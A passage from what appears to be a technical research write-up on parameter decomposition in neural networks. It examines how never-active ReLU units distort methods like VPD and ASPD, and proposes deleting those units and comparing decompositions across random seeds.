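Parameter decomposition removes most of the problem for W_out. A never-active unit always outputs zero, so its column in W_out has no effect on L_internal and the components don't have to reproduce it. Their reading vectors may still have nonzero entries for that unit, left over from the random initialization, but an analyst can set these to zero without changing the computation.

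The target for W_in still includes the negative sums of silent units, because W_in x contains every unit's weighted sum before the ReLU. In the layer with the silent row (a, b), the components must reproduce ax₁ + bx₂ on every input, although the ReLU sets it to zero. If live and silent units in the example layer have sums of similar size, half of L_internal would measure how well the components reproduce values that the network discards. The share would be larger if the silent units had unusually large negative sums, as units far from firing often do. Cutting the silent entries out of Wx and ŷ would fix this.

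Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Only the GPT-2 matrix was a W_in. To measure how interpretable the components were, they gave a language model four examples on which a component fired and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the GPT-2 matrix, the success rate was 68% for ASPD, 37% for VPD and 43% for VPD with L_internal added. On the matrices from the two larger models, VPD's success rate was close to 20%.

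These results support training on the output of the matrix itself, but they aren't evidence about silent units, because none of the three models uses plain ReLU units. Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's summing and masking losses to a related method. This generally made the method worse on many of their measures. This could be because the summing loss uses up components on weights that don't matter, but they did not test this.

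### Deleting silent units before decomposing

Deleting the never-active units before the decomposition removes the ambiguity for all of these methods. The subcomponents then have to sum only to the weights of the remaining units. No mask can activate a deleted unit, so no subcomponent gets a causal importance just for keeping it inactive.

Deleting the never-active units also saves memory. In the example layer, each subcomponent of W_in or W_out stores 512 numbers for one side of the matrix and 2,048 for the other. Deletion reduces the 2,048 to 1,024, so each subcomponent takes 40% less memory.

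A parameter decomposition is tied to the actual network because its parts add up to the original weights. Deleting the rows and columns of never-active units breaks this sum, but the analyst can restore it by keeping them as one extra part, labelled as silent. This part works like a Δ-component without a penalty, except that it contains only weights already known to have no effect on the reference data and is left out of the masking.

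The data used to identify never-active units need to match the data used for the decomposition. VPD's training run processed 400,000 batches of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens. A unit that never fired on a sample of a few million tokens could still fire about 2,000 times during such a run. The simplest safeguard is to use the outputs of the network without the deleted units as the training target, so that the decomposition describes one consistent network. The analyst can also run the original network on the same batches and restore any deleted unit that fires.

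An analyst can remove the silent units' entries from an existing decomposition. These are entries of u in subcomponents of W_in and entries of v in subcomponents of W_out. The shortened matrices are still rank-one and still add up to the rows and columns of the live units. A subcomponent that held only silent weights becomes zero and drops out. This corrects the lengths and similarities without new training, but not the causal importances, which may still include values that existed only to keep a unit silent.

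### Comparing runs from different random seeds

Repeating a decomposition from different random starts can show how much of it the losses determine. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for VPD by finding, for each subcomponent in one run, the most similar one in another run, and averaging the cosine similarities:

| Objects compared | Average similarity across runs | Average similarity before training |
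|---|---|---|
| u vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| v vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one matrices u vᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The runs agree much more than chance would predict, but far from completely. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations were more consistent, with single-layer ones scoring 0.81. Transcoders trained with an objective like VPD's scored 0.44 or less. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They suggest there may be a space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

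Silent units in a ReLU network would add to that space in a known way, so their contribution can be measured. An analyst would decompose the full network from several seeds, match subcomponents using only the live units' entries, and then compare the live and silent entries of each pair separately. If the silent entries agree much less than the live ones, the losses do not determine them. The difference would appear only in the u vectors of W_in and the v vectors of W_out, which have one entry per unit. VPD's published averages combine all the matrices, so they can't show this pattern.

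Silent entries can match across seeds even if they mean nothing, because every run has to reproduce the same silent rows. If two runs find the same reading vectors and divide the rows among them in the same way, their silent entries will match too. The analyst should therefore also decompose the smaller network, without the silent units, from the same number of seeds. If its subcomponents agree across runs better than the live entries did in the full network, the silent units were also changing how the decomposition divided up the live weights.
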